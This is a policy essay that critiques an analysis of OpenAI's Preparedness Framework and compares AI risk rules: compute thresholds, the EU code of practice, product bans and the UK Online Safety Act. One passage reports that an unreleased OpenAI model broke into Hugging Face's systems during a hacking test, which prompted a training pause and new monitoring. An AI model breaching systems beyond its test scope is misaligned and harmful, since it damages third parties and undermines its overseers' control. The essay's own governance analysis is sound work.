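The second finding seems too strong. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions. Leaving out a level at most removes an obstacle, so "allows" would be more accurate than "encourages". "Medium capabilities for severe harm" also sounds worse than it is, since OpenAI reserves High for models that significantly increase existing risks. Still, dropping the lower levels has a drawback. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's removal of political and personal persuasion from the risks it tracks, arguing that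 a company should evaluate risks long before they become problems.

The third finding is right about the chief executive's powers but leaves out important conditions, which Coggins and colleagues quote in an endnote. If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The clause still lets OpenAI's baseline move with its rivals' behavior, since one company's lapse can become a reason for another to relax its safeguards.

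The paper also wrongly states that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees him, citing the May 2024 announcement of its creation. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent body under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He remained on the board, so the oversight is not wholly separate from him, but it is more separate than the paper suggests.

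A document gets its force from institutions, just as Gibson's postbox affords mailing letters only where there is a postal service. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no law demands anything either. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them if they don't. A sentence in a framework that was only a request before the law took effect can therefore now be close to a demand. The paper acknowledges that it didn't systematically analyse the regulatory setting.

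Its modest conclusion, that the document guarantees no safety practice, was fair when published. Others reached a similar view without affordance theory. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, called the new structure more sensible than the old one but said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

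### What OpenAI did when a model reached the top level

A company may be stricter or more lenient in practice than its voluntary policy. Under the stricter Critical level of OpenAI's framework, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this rule.

In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, and new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power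 as the work it monitored. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release two days later, but the most advanced hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers.

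The halt clause therefore never clearly applied. While OpenAI was slowing down, it had only preliminary evidence that Astra was at the Critical level, and by the time it was sure, it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI itself decided whether Astra was at that level and whether the safeguards were specified, which supports Coggins and colleagues' point that the document can't force anyone to do much. But nobody could have predicted from the framework that OpenAI would also give up weeks of valuable training time, partly because of a break-in that no threshold covered.

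Anthropic has also gone beyond its policy. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public was probably its most important decision about access in 2026, and Anthropic says the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that Coggins and colleagues analysed, though no new version seems to have come out yet. In May, OpenAI had already published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice and keeps the older framework as the foundation. The new document sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for weapons and hacking, so the first of the three findings no longer describes everything OpenAI has promised to assess.

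### Counting computation

Legislators have often preferred to base legal duties on criteria that require no judgement about users. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

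For most language models, a common approximation of the training computation *C* is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it is just over. The extra data would hardly change what anyone could do with the model, but any line has cases like this, and a developer can at least work out which side it will be on before training starts.

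The formula doesn't account for tools, price, safeguards or users. The image models behind early nudification sites were trained with well under a hundredth of the computation set as the European threshold. ARTEX is a program that let attackers automate break-ins with cheap models, and isn't itself a model. A computation threshold would have missed both. It also treats Fable and Mythos as the same because they share one set of weights.

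Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the criteria include how many businesses and individuals use it. A weaker model with very many users can therefore come under the same rules as models above the threshold.

### "Model affordances" in the EU code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties. Its chapter on safety and security lists sources of large-scale risk under three headings: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and "model affordances" together with other sources.

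The last heading includes the model's access to tools and computing power, how the company releases it, how closely people supervise it, how easily someone could strip out its safeguards and how many people use it. It also covers the balance between attackers and defenders, including how many malicious people there might be and how able and motivated they are. Most of these are closer to conditions that determine what a model affords to whom than to affordances in Gibson's sense. Several correspond to terms in the formula for added harm that no test of a model can measure.

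Companies that sign must consider these sources when they identify risks and describe how harm could occur. Their evaluations can cover affordances and effects as well as capabilities. They must also update their report on a model if a change, such as giving it new tools, undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

But the code requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though they may add tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. A company could therefore write a careful account of who will use its model and still base its decision on a test score. Companies must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which gives regulators a chance to object if they examine the account of the users as closely as the score.

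### Rules about products

The EU's ban on nudification apps is based on what people do with a product. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. It applies from December 2 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

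An image model can't check whether the person in a photo has consented. A ban on the product avoids this problem, because when an app is advertised for undressing strangers, its purpose is clear. Regulators don't need to test the underlying model or know its size. General-purpose image editors are a harder case, since people can use some of them for the same purpose even if the maker doesn't advertise it.

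The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act comes closest to making affordance analysis a legal duty. Services where people share content must assess the risk from their "functionalities", the features that let users interact, such as direct messages, livestreams, anonymous profiles and suggested contacts. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes lists of the harms each feature tends to make easier, and companies must take these lists into account.

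The assessment also depends on who the users are. A direct message from a stranger is a minor nuisance to most adults but a common way for abusers to approach children. Ofcom therefore recommends that services where this is a risk stop strangers from messaging children and leave children out of suggested contacts. In Davis's terms, the same feature should *allow* an action for some users and *refuse* it for others.

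A service must also repeat its assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. This rule would be useful for AI. In 2026 Anthropic lowered prices, widened access and adjusted filters, and each change affected what people could do, whether or not it came with a new model.

The British system has limits as a precedent. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services that connect people with each other or help them search. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act applied to AI tools that do these things, which left it unclear whether it covered chatbots that only talk to one person at a time. Companies also assess the risks themselves, and a company may be slow to notice a danger in a feature that makes it money.

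### Choosing a trigger

Starting from the model has strong practical advantages. A developer can test it before anyone outside the company uses it, and regulators know whom to hold responsible. Rules about products usually apply later, and often to someone harder to find, such as the anonymous owner of a website hosted abroad. A rule about what users can do also would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, with no customers and no product.

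Model-based triggers work worst when someone other than the developer creates the danger by adding a website, a framework or further training. They also lose much of their value once every leading model has crossed the test threshold, because people can no longer use it to judge whether a new model is more worrying than the last.

The two kinds of rule can serve different purposes. A model's capabilities, or even the amount of computation used to train it, can determine which developers have to produce an assessment. Whether the safeguards are good enough should then depend on what particular people can do with the deployed system, and they should be reassessed after any significant change in tools, price or access. Anthropic's recommendations and the EU code already contain much of this, but Anthropic's recommendations come without a guarantee, and the EU code lets companies set their thresholds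 by capability alone.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the assessment before release has to cover the changes that others will probably make, including adding tools, retraining the model and removing every safeguard. Whoever later builds a product on the weights should take over the duty to assess what that product lets people do.
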